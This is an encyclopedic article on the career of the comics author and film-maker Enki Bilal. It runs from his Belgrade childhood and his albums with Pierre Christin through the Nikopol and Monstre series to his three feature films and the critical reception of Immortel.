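# Enki Bilal's career in comics and film, from Pilote to Bug

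## From Belgrade to Pilote and the books with Pierre Christin, 1951 to 1983

Enki Bilal (born Enes Bilal in Belgrade on 7 October 1951) is a French comics author, painter and film director. His best-known books are the Nikopol science-fiction trilogy, which he wrote and drew alone between 1980 and 1992, and *Partie de chasse* (1983), a thriller about ageing Communist leaders that he drew from a script by Pierre Christin. He has also directed three feature films. *Bug*, the series he began in 2017, is set in a near future in which all the world's digital data vanishes.

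Bilal works in bande dessinée, the French-language comics tradition. Its standard format is the album, a hardcover volume traditionally of about 50 to 80 pages. When he started out, many stories ran in instalments in a magazine before becoming albums. His magazine was *Pilote*, a weekly edited by René Goscinny, who also wrote *Asterix*. It carried the western *Blueberry* and the space adventure *Valérian*, and its content matured over the 1960s as its readers grew older.

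### Belgrade and Paris

Yugoslavia in the 1950s was a one-party Communist state under Josip Broz Tito, who had led the resistance to the German occupation. In the Festival de Cannes' 2019 *Interview with Enki Bilal, member of the Feature Film Jury*, Bilal called it "a small dictatorship run by a war hero" and said it put on a surprising number of films and plays for children. His father, a tailor who had dressed Tito, refused to join the Communist Party and left for Paris in 1956. According to the comics writer Paul Gravett in *Enki Bilal*, the rest of the family was secretly planning to leave too, and Bilal gave this away when he was scolded in class. His teacher went home with him to question his mother. The teacher could have informed on the family, but she wanted their flat, so she had her husband arrange their exit papers.

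Bilal saw his first American western in Belgrade when he was seven or eight, and was amazed that such a film could reach the city at all. He began watching westerns on Sundays and drawing his own versions when he got home. He also read comics in the children's supplement of the newspaper *Politika*, which printed Donald Duck and American science-fiction strips in translation.

Gravett dates Bilal's move to Paris to 1961, while The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Bilal, Enki* gives 1960. Gravett says he met Goscinny at fifteen, but File 770's *Titan Comics Adds "Legends of Today" to The Bilal Library* gives his age as fourteen. The French language was new to him. He told the journalist Ayşegül Sert, in *Enki Bilal on the Frightening Speed of the Digital Revolution*, that he became French through the language and that a well-made French sentence could move him physically. He read everything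 from Baudelaire to *Tintin*.

Distance also changed his view of politics. In ArtReview's *Enki Bilal* (2013), he says that by sixteen or seventeen he had decided communism was a failure, especially the Soviet model. He does not include Tito in that judgment. He thinks Tito held Yugoslavia together and never let him down, and that what followed was far worse.

### The new boy at Pilote

Goscinny liked the pages the teenage Bilal brought him and told him to finish school first. Bilal did, then briefly studied literature and fine art and worked a series of dead-end jobs. In 1971 he entered a *Pilote* talent contest with a two-page colour story modelled on the prehistoric opening of Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the film he still says influenced him most. He won in the "realistic" category, and Jean-Claude Mézières, the artist of *Valérian* and one of his heroes, drove him to the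 prize-giving. *Pilote* printed his first professional story, *Le Bol maudit* ("The Cursed Bowl"), in 1972, and a first collection of his short science fiction followed within a few years.

At the time, new magazines such as *L'Écho des savanes* and *Métal hurlant* were breaking French comics' old rules on subject and style, and artists competed to show who could draw best. In *Enki Bilal*, an interview with Pellerin and Taillon (1984) for the Quebec magazine *Nuit blanche*, Bilal recalled with some irony that people would cobble together a three-line plot as an excuse for ten pages of showing off, and that he had done it too. His longest science-fiction story of those years was *Exterminateur 17* (1979), which he drew for *Métal hurlant* from a script by Jean-Pierre Dionnet.

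His early style depends on dense hatching, fine parallel ink strokes that build up shadow and volume. Critics traced it to Moebius, the name Jean Giraud used for his science fiction. The comparison annoyed Bilal, who told Pellerin and Taillon that at seventeen or eighteen he had worked with Gustave Doré's engravings in front of him to see how Doré did it.

### Christin's towns, Bilal's monsters

Mézières introduced Bilal to his childhood friend Pierre Christin, the writer of *Valérian*. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction dates Bilal and Christin's meeting to 1973. Christin was thirteen years older than Bilal, held a doctorate in literature, had taught in Salt Lake City and had helped found a journalism school in Bordeaux. He had almost no background in comics when he began writing them. According to Lambiek's *Pierre Christin*, his influences came mostly from literature, sociology and ethnology.

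Christin's model was his own *Rumeurs sur le Rouergue*, a story about multinational companies moving into a traditional corner of rural France, which *Pilote* had run in 1972 with art by Jacques Tardi. Tardi did not much enjoy the job and left to make his own books. Christin had also meant his next script, *La Croisière des oubliés*, for Tardi, and offered it to Bilal.

Christin set his stories in real French regions and expected the artist to travel there and get the details right, but Bilal preferred fantasy. "Drawing with devilish precision houses in Britanny or Citroen cars was hell!" he told Gravett. He persuaded Christin to include some supernatural elements, partly on the model of the American horror writer H. P. Lovecraft. The compromise shaped the three albums of the *Légendes d'aujourd'hui* ("Legends of Today"), which each begin with a dispute over land, the army or jobs that readers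 could have found in the newspaper, and then introduce something impossible.

In *La Croisière des oubliés* (1975), a village in the Landes, in south-west France, floats into the air after military experiments nearby, and the inhabitants adapt their daily routine to life aloft. In *Le Vaisseau de pierre* (1976), the people of a Breton fishing port ally themselves with old Celtic powers against property developers. *La Ville qui n'existait pas* (1977) is about unemployment in a working-class town in the north, which the characters try to remedy by building a utopia. In all three books, an enigmatic man with supernatural powers appears, and the locals end up fighting the police, the army or other authorities.

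The sympathies clearly lie with traditional communities. The publisher's description on File 770 sets them against the police, the army and everyone else in power, whose conduct it describes as very controversial at the time. The magic is harder to judge, because it gives ordinary people victories over developers that real villages rarely win, which could be read as consolation. The third album at least deals with what follows, since its characters have to live in the ideal town once they have it. Bilal's comments don't settle the question. He told Sert in 2021 that he accepts the *Légendes* as part of his life but finds it hard to look back at them.

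Bilal and Christin kept the same way of working. Bilal explained to Pellerin and Taillon that he and Christin first agreed on a subject and each did his own research, Christin on history, economics and politics, and Bilal on how things looked. Christin then broke the story down into scenes, and Bilal staged them much as a film director would. Christin liked his artists to surprise him. In 1989 he said in *Les mauvaises lectures* that most of what a scriptwriter types is meant only for the artist, and that the better the comic, the more completely that text dissolves into the drawing. An album took them a year and a half to two years, though *Partie de chasse* took three.

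### Les Phalanges de l'ordre noir

The supernatural disappears in *Les Phalanges de l'ordre noir* (1979, in English *The Black Order Brigade*). A fascist group with roots in the Spanish Civil War of 1936 to 1939 murders everyone in a small village in Aragon. Pritchard, an English journalist who fought on the Republican side, recognises the old enemy and calls up his comrades from the International Brigades, the foreign volunteers who had defended the Republic. They have scattered in the forty years since the war. One works for Israeli intelligence and another writes films in Hollywood, while others include an Italian judge, a famous Polish author and a priest. Though old and in poor health, they set off across Europe to hunt down the killers, who are their own age.

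Publishers Weekly's *The Chaos Effect* describes the book as a bleak inversion of the adventure story in which heroes win back their youth, because the group grows less and less sure of what it means to do and the mission falls apart. Europe in the late 1970s had armed groups on the far left and the far right, and Bilal was proud that a comic had taken on terrorism at all. The politics are uncomfortable because Christin, a man of the left, plainly respects the heroes' anti-fascist cause, yet they answer a massacre with a private war.

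Christin also hid a reason to doubt the narration. He had long believed that comics could not do interior monologue, since readers see characters from outside and know only what they say and do, but he tried it here without telling anyone. The words occasionally do not quite match the picture beside them, and only the last images explain why, by revealing that one man has been telling the whole story. In 1989, Christin asked how we can be sure that this man did not lie.

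### Partie de chasse

Bilal asked for the next story to be set in Eastern Europe. That story, *Partie de chasse* (*The Hunting Party*), began running in *Pilote* in 1981, and Dargaud published the album in 1983. In 1980, Bilal had brought out *La Foire aux immortels*, the first album he wrote himself.

Vassili Chevchenko crosses Poland at night on a Soviet train. Born in 1895, he fought in the revolution of 1917 and later became an officer of the Soviet secret police. He is now partly paralysed and cannot speak, but he has kept much of his influence. He has invited old allies from several Communist countries to a bear hunt on a Polish estate. A young French student comes as interpreter, and the reader learns who everyone is along with him.

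Most of the book consists of the characters' memories. Nicolescu, a Romanian, ran purges in 1948, lost power in 1952 and regained it in 1957 through the next purge. Strojanov, a Bulgarian, was the only one of his colleagues to escape hanging for "Titoism", or sympathy with Yugoslavia, where Bilal grew up. He dreams of a grey beast with sharp teeth rising over the snow, and suspects that it is either himself or the Party. Another guest, Schütz, finds such talk childish and boasts of having voted against the rehabilitation of Kafka. Chevchenko's aide Golozov tells the student the old man's life story, but warns that there are as many versions of it as there are of Soviet history.

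Each new leadership rewrote the official account and had disgraced comrades painted out of the pictures, a habit The Slings and Arrows singles out in its review of *The Hunting Party*.

The guests have come to the hunt to kill a rising member of the Soviet Politburo and pass his death off as an accident. Readers differ on the motive. Gravett sees an old man clinging to power by removing a possible successor. The Slings and Arrows reads the plot as an argument about how the Soviet bloc might become more liberal, and the victim's politics support that reading, since he is a Stalinist who wants to keep the bloc as it is. Chevchenko could have both motives, because he has spent his life confusing the good of the Party with his own survival.

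### Did the authors foresee the Soviet collapse?

Many accounts of Bilal's career credit him with prophecy in *Partie de chasse*. The Fonds Hélène et Édouard Leclerc's exhibition text *Partie de chasse, Épitaphe* (2021) says he foresaw the fall of the Berlin Wall and the end of communism. Gravett calls the ailing Chevchenko a "symbol and portent" of the Soviet Union's disintegration. Bilal went further in 2013, when he told ArtReview that he and Christin had shown the fall of the Wall in the book.

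In the 1983 story, Bilal and Christin show a ruling generation that has stopped believing in its own cause and can change policy only by murder. They do not literally predict the collapse of the Eastern Bloc. No wall falls, no crowds fill the streets, and no country leaves the bloc. The conspirators assume the system will outlive them, which is why they care so much who inherits it. If the plot resembles any later event, it loosely resembles the attempt at reform from the top that Mikhail Gorbachev began after 1985.

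Later editions make the book look more prophetic than it was, because they print the original story alongside material added after the Communist governments of Eastern Europe had fallen. In 1990, Christin and Bilal added an epilogue, *Épitaphe*, in which Bilal drew a cracked red star at the bottom of a ruined swimming pool. A second addition, *La Huitième Sœur* (2013), deals with present-day Russia.

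The back cover of Bilal and Christin's *Partie de chasse* (2014) says they were among the first to depict the worm-eaten state of the communist system from the inside, which seems fair. It also says that in 1983 everyone still believed in communism's future, whether they hoped for it or feared it. That is harder to accept, because Bilal had given up on the Soviet model as a teenager, and Poland, where the story takes place, had been under martial law since December 1981.

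Bilal's earliest comments are also more modest than his later ones. In 1984 he told Pellerin and Taillon, with evident pleasure, that television news had invited him and Christin to discuss the situation in Eastern Europe, as if they had written a political essay. He was describing a book about the present. By 2013 he was explaining his "talent" for prediction by saying that a journalist has to stop at what he can verify, while an artist can carry on. Christin was less specific when the two met again for Casemate (2019), a French comics magazine, and said that the wish to talk about the future had always united them. Bilal added that they kept history in the rear-view mirror. His remark describes *Partie de chasse* better, because nearly all the important events in the book have already happened.

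Bilal and Christin kept working together, but no longer on long comics. For *Los Angeles* (1984), they spent a month in the city looking for a forgotten film actress they had invented, and Bilal painted the characters over his black-and-white photographs. For *Cœurs sanglants* (1988), Christin returned to odd news items, the subject of his doctorate. He also co-wrote Bilal's first film, *Bunker Palace Hôtel*. Bilal told Pellerin and Taillon that he could not imagine working with any other scriptwriter, but that he was happier working alone. After three years on *Partie de chasse*, he told them, he was going back to the sequel to *La Foire aux immortels*.

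## The Nikopol trilogy and the Monstre tetralogy, 1980 to 2007

In 1984 Bilal returned to the sequel to *La Foire aux immortels* (1980), a story he had largely made up as he drew it. As a beginner he had followed the usual advice and written the whole script first. He told Sert that this did not satisfy him, so he switched. According to Gravett, he went back and forth between a writing desk and a drawing board for *La Foire aux immortels* and let the plot develop by intuition. He still worked that way in 2021, when, on page ten of a new book, he knew only what would happen on the next four pages.

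Bilal did have some method. In 1984 he told Pellerin and Taillon that Christin had given him a sense of rigour, and that he was more careful when the script was his own. He also draws his pages strictly in order, and his impatience to reach the exciting scenes gets him through the dull ones. When he worked with Christin, he sometimes woke up wanting to skip ahead to an exciting scene, but he says in Casemate's *Le Bug de Bilal* (2017) that doing so wrecks an album.

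### From inked pages to painted panels

Before *La Foire*, Bilal would finish a detailed drawing in black ink before adding colour. The ink settled every outline, so someone else could do the colouring, as his partner Patricia had on *La Croisière des oubliés*. For *La Foire*, he pencilled lightly and painted straight onto the drawing in acrylic, pastel and crayon, a technique called direct colour. He could now create light and volume with paint as well as hatching. He still used some ink. The collectors' site 2DGalleries lists India ink among the materials of page 39, along with acrylic, crayon and oil pastel.

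That page is a single sheet, 43 by 31 centimetres. Bilal later began to paint each panel as a separate picture and assemble the page afterwards. He did not tell Casemate when he started, but he was probably doing it by *Le Sommeil du monstre* (1998). 2DGalleries' *Le Sommeil du Monstre* (2014), posted by a collector, shows an original from that album with only the first panel of page four, in ink, gouache and oil pastel on board. The original measures 25.5 by 38.5 centimetres, about three-quarters of the area of the whole 1980 page.

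Bilal compares the method to doing a jigsaw puzzle. An artist who paints a full page and then wants to slow a scene down or reverse two actions often has to start the page again, and so may leave it alone. Bilal can move the panels around, which suits someone who doesn't yet know what will happen five pages later.

Finishing every panel as a painting may also have made Bilal's comics more static, since it gives an artist less reason to draw pictures that only make sense next to their neighbours. According to The Slings and Arrows' review of *The Dormant Beast*, the first Monstre album, Bilal avoids showing movement wherever he can, and captions are as common as dialogue.

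### La Foire aux immortels

Paris in 2023 is a decaying city full of aliens, ruled by a fascist dictator called Jean-Ferdinand Choublanc. A stone pyramid belonging to the gods of ancient Egypt hovers overhead. The gods have run out of fuel and need the city to supply it, and Choublanc demands immortality in exchange.

Alcide Nikopol, whom Bilal named after a Ukrainian city, falls back to Earth in the middle of these negotiations. The government of the time had frozen him and put him into orbit for refusing to fight. Most accounts put his sentence at thirty years, though Gravett says twenty. He has not aged, but he loses a leg on his return. Horus, a falcon-headed god who has broken with the others, forges him a metal one and proposes a bargain. Horus will live in Nikopol's body and use it to bring down Choublanc.

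Bilal gave Nikopol the face of the Swiss actor Bruno Ganz. He told Pellerin and Taillon that Ganz was not yet well known, and that he saw him as a man whom others manipulate a little, as in Wim Wenders's film *The American Friend*. It was a good choice for a hero whom a god controls for much of the book. Nikopol helps overthrow the dictator, but sharing his mind with the god drives him mad. He ends up in an asylum reciting Baudelaire, and his son, who is now the same age and looks exactly like him, takes over the city. Bilal told Paquin (2005), in *Enki Bilal Immortel (ad vitam)*, that he had found a kind of madness in Baudelaire's words, which came back to him when he was writing Nikopol.

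The album also has a violent ice-hockey match, which readers compared to the film *Rollerball*. Bilal said he did not see the film until about three years after the book came out. He had watched hockey as a boy in Yugoslavia and loved the players, who looked to him like extraterrestrials brawling on white ice.

Paquin describes the regime as Mussolini's Italy moved into the future, and says that Tito's Yugoslavia partly inspired the setting. Both comparisons are Paquin's own. Bilal didn't dispute the remark about Mussolini, but he went on to talk about something else. The Italian influence is easy to see because the government is openly fascist, but the Yugoslav influence is harder to identify. Choublanc is certainly not a portrait of Tito, of whom Bilal has always spoken with some respect. If Yugoslavia is in the book, it is more likely in how people live in this Paris, where one leader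 is at the centre of public life and everyone else is careful about what they say.

### Jill Bioskop and the chess boxers

*La Femme piège* (1986), a smaller and stranger story, follows Jill Bioskop, a blue-haired journalist who reports from London and Berlin in 2025 and sends her articles back in time to 1993. Copies of the album came with a mock issue of the newspaper *Libération* containing her reports. Jill takes pills to forget. She believes she has killed several men, but neither she nor the reader can be sure which of her memories are true. Nikopol and Horus, together again, find her in Berlin.

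There is much less politics here than in *La Foire*. The ruined cities are mainly a background for three damaged characters, one of them a god. Bilal told Paquin that he always needs to put love in a setting of violence or pain, because danger makes touch more precious. He also told Cafébabel, in *Enki Bilal*, that there was a little of him in all his characters, including Jill and Nikopol.

In *Froid Équateur* (1992), Nikopol's son crosses Africa by train toward Équateur City, looking for his father. The city is freezing cold even though it lies on the equator. The elder Nikopol is there under the name Loopkin, an anagram of his own, and competes in chess boxing. In Bilal's version of the sport, two men fight a complete boxing match and then play chess.

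The Dutch artist Iepe Rubingh took the idea of chess boxing from Bilal's book and turned it into a real sport in 2003. He changed the format so that short rounds of boxing and chess alternate, and a competitor can win by knockout or checkmate.

The trilogy made Bilal one of the best-known comics authors in France. In 1987, the year after *La Femme piège*, he received the Grand Prix of the Angoulême festival, the main French comics prize, which honours an author's whole work. *Froid Équateur* had a first print run of over 150,000 copies. Most accounts say the literary magazine *Lire* named it book of the year, but France Diplomatie's *Scenario Bilal* says only that *Lire* considered it one of the year's best. Bilal later turned the first two albums into a film, *Immortel*.

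### Eighteen days in Sarajevo

Yugoslavia was at war while *Froid Équateur* was in the shops. The federation had begun to break up in 1991, and from 1992 Bosnian Serb forces besieged and shelled Sarajevo for nearly four years. Bilal's father was Bosnian, and the family used to visit relatives in Sarajevo in Bilal's childhood. He remembered being apprehensive there because the city seemed so different from Belgrade, with what he described to Sert as an unbelievable mix of faces, histories and religions. The war haunted him, and his next series grew out of it.

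Nike Hatzfeld, the hero of *Le Sommeil du monstre* (1998), has hypermnesia, an abnormally complete memory. At thirty-three, he remembers the first days of his life in Sarajevo's Koševo hospital, where shells came through the roof and he shared a bed with two other orphans, Amir and Leyla. At eighteen days old, he swore to find them again and always protect them. As he searches for them, he recalls those days in reverse order, from the eighteenth to the first.

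Bilal's *Le sommeil du monstre* (1998) is set in 2026. That year appears twice in the publisher's summary in the library record, and it fits the age of the hero, who was born in 1993. Some reference works set the story in 2023, perhaps through confusion with *La Foire*.

Bilal knew that a baby who makes vows is hard to believe in. In September 1999 he told Appriou, in *Interview with Enki Bilal (2)*, that he had decided never to draw the three infants because seeing them ruined everything. Readers get only the adult Nike's account of what he heard and saw. The cover shows the three as adults, lying in the positions they probably had in the hospital bed. Bilal had not been in Sarajevo during the war, so he built the hospital from books and news reports and filled in the rest himself.

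The hospital passages are simple and direct. On the tenth day, Nike hears thunder and is comforted because he can tell it is louder than the guns. Bilal told Appriou that he meant this as optimism, because a newborn who can distinguish natural fire from artificial fire has found something stronger than the people trying to kill him.

The world of 2026 is much more crowded. Flying cars converted from classic models fill the air between unexplained cables, and a scientist controls people through computerised flies. Bilal told Casemate that he still found cars in the street boring to draw, but liked flying vehicles because hanging them in the air was more fun.

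The scientist is Optus Warhole, who calls himself the incarnation of supreme evil. Much of the violence comes from the Obscurantis Order, an alliance of extremists from the three monotheistic religions who want to destroy science, culture and memory. Bilal told ArtReview that the idea began in 1995, when he read a report on the Taliban in Afghanistan. At the time, foreign mujahideen were fighting on the Bosnian side and Serbian ultranationalists on the other. He thought the French media talked constantly about nationalism but did not dare call the conflict a war of religions. He imagined the extremists joining forces, asked himself which symbols of the West they would attack first, and thought of New York.

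Bilal calls this his "greatest prediction" because he was working on the album in 1997, four years before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The claim is stronger than the one about the Berlin Wall, since he worked out both a motive and a target. But Islamist militants had already bombed the World Trade Center in February 1993, so New York was not an unlikely guess. The Order itself looks less like a forecast, because extremists of different faiths have mostly fought each other, as they did in Bosnia.

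### The war, memory and forgetting

Bilal insisted to Appriou that *Le Sommeil du monstre* was not an album about Yugoslavia. He wanted eighteen days in one hospital to stand for the defeat of communism and the way history repeats itself when people handle memory badly. Still, his opinions about Yugoslavia explain much of the book.

Bilal thought that an obsession with identity had helped cause the war. As a boy he had been pleased to live among Serbs, Croats, Slovenes and Muslims without knowing what the words meant. Looking back, he called himself naive, because Tito's system had only frozen the old hostilities. After Tito died, the economy fell into crisis, communist ideology collapsed, and frightened people listened to leaders such as Slobodan Milošević in Serbia and Franjo Tuđman in Croatia. In the album, a journalist interviews Nike at length and asks only at the end whether he is Serbian,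 Croatian or Muslim. Bilal's own answer, quoted in the WARM Foundation's *Enki Bilal*, is that he feels Bosnian through his father, Serbian by birthplace and Croatian through his childhood friends.

This is why he objected to accounts that divided the war into a good side and an evil side. He told Sert that Europeans and Americans had oversimplified it. He told Cafébabel there were "no sides to take", and criticised both the French intellectuals who had taken sides and Germany's rush to recognise Croatia, which he believed had sped up the collapse. He said his own loyalty was to the victims.

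But the sides in Sarajevo were not equal. One army held the hills with heavy artillery, and most of the people under fire were civilians. Many who supported Bosnia at the time argued that talk of complexity gave Western governments an excuse to do nothing. Bilal's position is less neutral than it sounds, though. He told Appriou that the men shelling the city were reactionaries, idiots and drunks, and he made Serbian nationalism his first example of what had gone wrong. He was willing to blame people for what they did but refused to blame a whole nation, particularly one he half belonged to.

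His most debatable idea is about forgetting. He told Appriou that too much memory is harmful, citing the Serbian nationalists' talk of roots and of ancestral blood in the soil. He thought Western societies had the opposite fault and let memory fade. In his view, Sarajevo before the war had found a balance between the two, and rebuilding it would mean "accepting the idea of controlled amnesia".

He did not explain who would do the controlling. Forgetting is convenient for the guilty. In 1999 many Bosnian families were still searching for their dead, and the war crimes tribunal in The Hague depended on witnesses' memories. Nike is also a poor example of the value of forgetting, because Bilal calls him a witness who records everything, and without his memory he would never look for Amir and Leyla. The idea makes more sense if it applies only to inherited grievances. Nike remembers what happened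 to him and to the two children beside him, whereas the nationalists Bilal had in mind claimed to remember wrongs done centuries before they were born.

### Warhole the artist

Bilal took five years over the second album, *32 décembre* (2003), and by then his subject had shifted. Warhole, who had used religion to spread terror, returns as a fashionable artist who sells terror as art. His new name, Holeraw, is an anagram of Warhole, which already suggested Andy Warhol. He stages an "All White Happening", at which everything has to be white, including the guests' clothes, so that blood will show up better.

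It is a sharp joke about the art world, and it continues Bilal's interest in people who manipulate others. It also takes the series far from the hospital. Spectacle replaces fanaticism as the main danger, and the plot becomes so tangled that many readers complained they could not follow it. The orphans' vow connects the four books. In *Rendez-vous à Paris* (2006) they are still trying to reach one another, and *Quatre ?* (2007) ends the story. The question in that last title goes back to the first album, where Amir's companion Sacha joins the three orphans as what the publisher's summary calls the fourth piece of the puzzle.

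Despite its difficulty, *Rendez-vous à Paris* was the best-selling comic in the French-language market in the week to 2 June 2006, according to Spurgeon (2006), in *Checking In On The French Top 10*, with a book by Jacques Tardi in second place. The figure of 280,000 copies often given for the album comes from the French comics critics' association (ACBD). Beaty (2007), in *Bart Beaty on the ACBD Status Report for 2006*, first presented this as sales, then added a correction that the association counts first print runs, which may differ from the number of copies sold to readers. In the association's summary of the year, *La bande dessinée en 2006* (ACBD, 2006), the album appears beside *Lucky Luke* and *Thorgal*, both long-running family favourites.

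The publisher printed 240,000 copies of *Quatre ?*. Ratier's *2007 : Diversité et vitalité* (2007) lists this among the year's ten largest print runs, excluding manga, and estimates that an ordinary comic sold around 6,000 copies. The print run was smaller than the previous volume's, but this may not mean much, since Ratier also found that publishers were cutting the print runs of some of their biggest series.

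Bilal did less well in the English-speaking world. He had been a star of the American magazine *Heavy Metal* in the 1980s, but The Slings and Arrows says his reputation there had fallen considerably by 2002, when *Le Sommeil du monstre* came out in translation. English readers waited years for a complete edition of the four albums. In France, collectors had begun to compete for his originals. He told ArtReview that at his first sale with the Paris auction house Artcurial, in 2007, a modest portrait of a woman estimated at €6,000 sold for €93,000.

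## The films: Bunker Palace Hôtel, Tykho Moon and Immortel

Bilal directed his three features between these albums. *Bunker Palace Hôtel* (1989) came out between the second and third Nikopol books, *Tykho Moon* (1996) between the trilogy and *Le Sommeil du monstre*, and *Immortel (ad vitam)* (2004) halfway through the Monstre tetralogy. He had long drawn ideas from films. He told the Festival de Cannes that once *Pilote* began printing his stories, he watched a hundred times more films than he read comics, and in 2019 he was still watching fifteen to twenty films a month.

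### Work for other directors

Bilal designed the poster for Alain Resnais's *La Vie est un roman* (1983) and painted part of its scenery on glass. Resnais, a comics enthusiast, had wanted to film *Dick Tracy* but could not convince the producers.

Michael Mann called Bilal while shooting the horror film *The Keep* (1983) because he disliked the look of the film's monster. Bilal flew out the same day and spent three days with the crew down a mine in Wales. Mann already knew his albums. According to Gravett, Mann told Bilal that books by French artists such as Moebius, Mézières and Bilal lay around in every American studio, and that film-makers had been copying them for years.

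For *The Name of the Rose* (1986), Jean-Jacques Annaud asked several comics artists to each draw two scenes of their choice from the script, and he based his filming on their drawings. Bilal turned down Emir Kusturica, who wanted him for *Underground* (1995) and sent him an enormous screenplay in Serbo-Croat. Bilal's stage work includes designs for the choreographer Angelin Preljocaj's production of Prokofiev's ballet *Romeo and Juliet*.

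Bilal learned most about adaptation from a film that was never made. The Italian director Ettore Scola wanted to film *Les Phalanges de l'ordre noir*, and Christin wrote a first script that followed the album faithfully. Scola had his script supervisor time it, and the 78-page album would have made a film of four and a half hours, or about three and a half minutes a page. After five months, Bilal and Christin accepted that it would not work. A comics artist can move between countries or decades in half a dozen panels because readers fill in the rest, but a film crew has to stage much more of it. Bilal told Paquin this story in 2004 to explain why he had not reread his own albums before filming them.

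### Bunker Palace Hôtel

Bilal wrote *Bunker Palace Hôtel*, his first feature, with Christin and shot it in Belgrade, with guidance from Resnais. A revolution has broken out in an imaginary dictatorship. The men in power hurry to a luxurious underground shelter built for this emergency and wait for their leader, who does not arrive. A rebel spy gets in and watches them fall apart. Jean-Louis Trintignant and Carole Bouquet lead a strong cast that also includes Maria Schneider and Jean-Pierre Léaud.

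Bilal had little money, but the subject suited him. The streets above look like those of a Communist capital in decline, and the officials drive big 1950s saloon cars. *Bunker Palace Hotel (1989)*, a review on the fantastic cinema site Moria, describes androids so badly maintained that they break guests' bones while massaging them. Later the heating fails and everyone huddles together. The rebels speak a forbidden language, which turns out to be Russian. In *Partie de chasse*, Russian was the language of the people in charge, so the film is not a simple allegory of the Soviet bloc.

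*Bunker Palace Hôtel* opened in France on 14 June 1989, five months before the fall of the Berlin Wall. It might support Bilal's claim to have foreseen the end of communism better than *Partie de chasse* does, since in this film a revolution drives the rulers out. But the subject was already topical, as Poland had held partly free elections ten days before the film opened.

### Tykho Moon

Bilal wrote the script for his second feature, *Tykho Moon*, with the novelist Dan Franck. Michel Piccoli plays Mac Bee, the dictator of a colony on the Moon that imitates Paris. He has an illness that causes blue blotches, and someone is murdering his family. Only the cells of Tykho Moon, an earlier donor who supposedly died in a hospital fire, can save him. Pamphlets appear saying that Tykho Moon is alive. Meanwhile, a sculptor who has lost his memory (Johan Leysen) takes up with a young woman (Julie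 Delpy) who seems to be involved in the killings.

For *Tykho Moon*, Bilal again had to suggest a whole world on a small budget. Christian Sauvé's *Tykho Moon (1996)* compares the film with Jean-Luc Godard's *Alphaville* (1965), in which ordinary Paris stands in for a city of the future. Sauvé thinks Godard's film is far better, and complains that Bilal's idea of set design was to fill a room with rubbish. The reviewer in Moria's *Tykho Moon (1996)* was nearly halfway through the film before he clearly understood what was happening, and he never found out why most of the characters did what they did. On his first viewing he missed the opening titles that set the film on the Moon, and realised where it was set only at the end.

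No French distributor wanted the film. It finally opened in France in March 1997 on nine screens and took about $36,000 in its first week. Bilal told Paquin that the critics had savaged it, and that a French DVD later came out without his permission, with terrible picture and sound. But the film was a big hit in Japan, according to Screen Daily, a film trade publication. The Japan Times' *Future through sepia colored glasses* (2004) calls it Bilal's breakthrough.

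Bilal was willing to call *Tykho Moon* a failure, but only because failure is now judged by ticket sales. He stood by the film-making completely. He particularly liked the fluid camera movement, which he found much harder to achieve once he began working with digital images.

### Making Immortel

After that rejection, Bilal was preparing another small film, which he described as one of urgency and resistance. British and American companies were trying to buy the rights to the Nikopol trilogy, but he did not want to sell. Then the producer Charles Gassot came to his studio and said new software made it possible to film the trilogy in France. He offered Bilal a free hand with the script and a budget of about €22 million.

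With the Scola script in mind, Bilal guessed that a faithful film of the first two albums would last five and a half hours. He was afraid that if he reread them he would want to keep everything, so he worked from memory while the science-fiction writer Serge Lehman reread them and suggested what to use.

*Immortel* moves the story from Paris in 2023 to New York in 2095. The gods have sentenced Horus to lose his immortality and given him seven days on Earth, where he plans to father a child. He needs a human body, but most people are so genetically modified that they die when he enters them. Nikopol (Thomas Kretschmann) is an exception because he has been frozen for nearly thirty years. Jill (Linda Hardy), a blue-haired woman who is not quite human, is one of the few who can bear a god's child. Charlotte Rampling plays Elma Turner, the doctor who protects her.

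In *Immortel*, a company called Eugenics runs the city in place of Choublanc's fascists. When Paquin suggested that this was hardly a political film, Bilal agreed and said he would have made something stronger if he had wanted one. He thought political awareness had disappeared, and cited that year's American election between Bush and Kerry as proof that ideology was finished. Nikopol is now a hero of the resistance, and his sayings float in the air above the city. Bilal deliberately made him a relic of the twentieth century.

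Bilal wanted "an intimate film with Hollywood means" about Jill, Horus and Nikopol, whom he called a couple of three. That description plays down the conduct of Horus, who uses Nikopol's body to have sex with Jill while Nikopol objects that this is assault.

The Japanese and Korean co-producers of *Immortel* required a film in English. Bilal included poetry by Baudelaire, whom he called his Trojan horse. As Nikopol thaws out on a Manhattan bridge, the first words he remembers are from *Une charogne*, Baudelaire's poem about a rotting carcass.

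Bilal distrusted the coldness of computer images, so he insisted on real actors for the main parts. Gassot, who had his own doubts, agreed. They then arranged with the effects company Duran to create other characters entirely by computer. Altogether, 210 computer artists worked on the sets and figures.

Bilal says the medical dictatorship came out of this arrangement. If people in 2095 were experimenting with synthetic skin that lasted longer than their own, the audience would have a reason to accept faces that looked artificial. He admitted that the story also gave him an excuse if the effects failed. "And that's what happened," he told Paquin. He was not entirely satisfied with the figures, but he could say that the characters had overdone the synthetic skin.

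The shoot began with five weeks on real studio sets, including Jill's hotel room and bathroom, a bar and the doctor's office. Bilal was grateful for these scenes, which he called real cinema, because they let the actors get to know their characters and each other. In the sixth week they moved to an empty studio with a green background that the computer artists would later replace. Film crews often used blue for this, but Jill's blue hair would have vanished with the background. Hardy filmed her walk along a beam high above Manhattan in the green studio.

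Bilal had drawn a precise storyboard that fixed the angle and perspective of each shot, but the actors had only a vague idea of where they were supposed to be, and Rampling at first found it hard to concentrate. Technical limits sometimes forced the camera to stay still. Bilal tried to make up for this by moving it around the actors in the intimate scenes.

### The case against Immortel, and Bilal's reply

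Nearly everyone liked the look of the city, but some reviewers disliked the digital characters. ScreenAnarchy's *Immortel Review* (2004) accuses the distributor of misleading viewers with a trailer that showed the three leads but hid that almost all the other characters were computer-generated. The reviewer thought these characters were of "computer game quality" and varied wildly from one scene to the next. A French game studio, Quantic Dream, had in fact done some of the digital work. Teleport City's *Immortel* (2026) also criticizes the "very poorly rendered" gods.

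Bilal's synthetic-skin explanation does not help much with these objections. It may account for a senator's waxy look, but not for the Egyptian gods, who have no synthetic skin, or for why some characters look better than others. Film Threat's *Immortal (DVD)* also objects that when a film keeps switching between real and computer-made places, the audience starts inspecting the backgrounds and loses track of the story.

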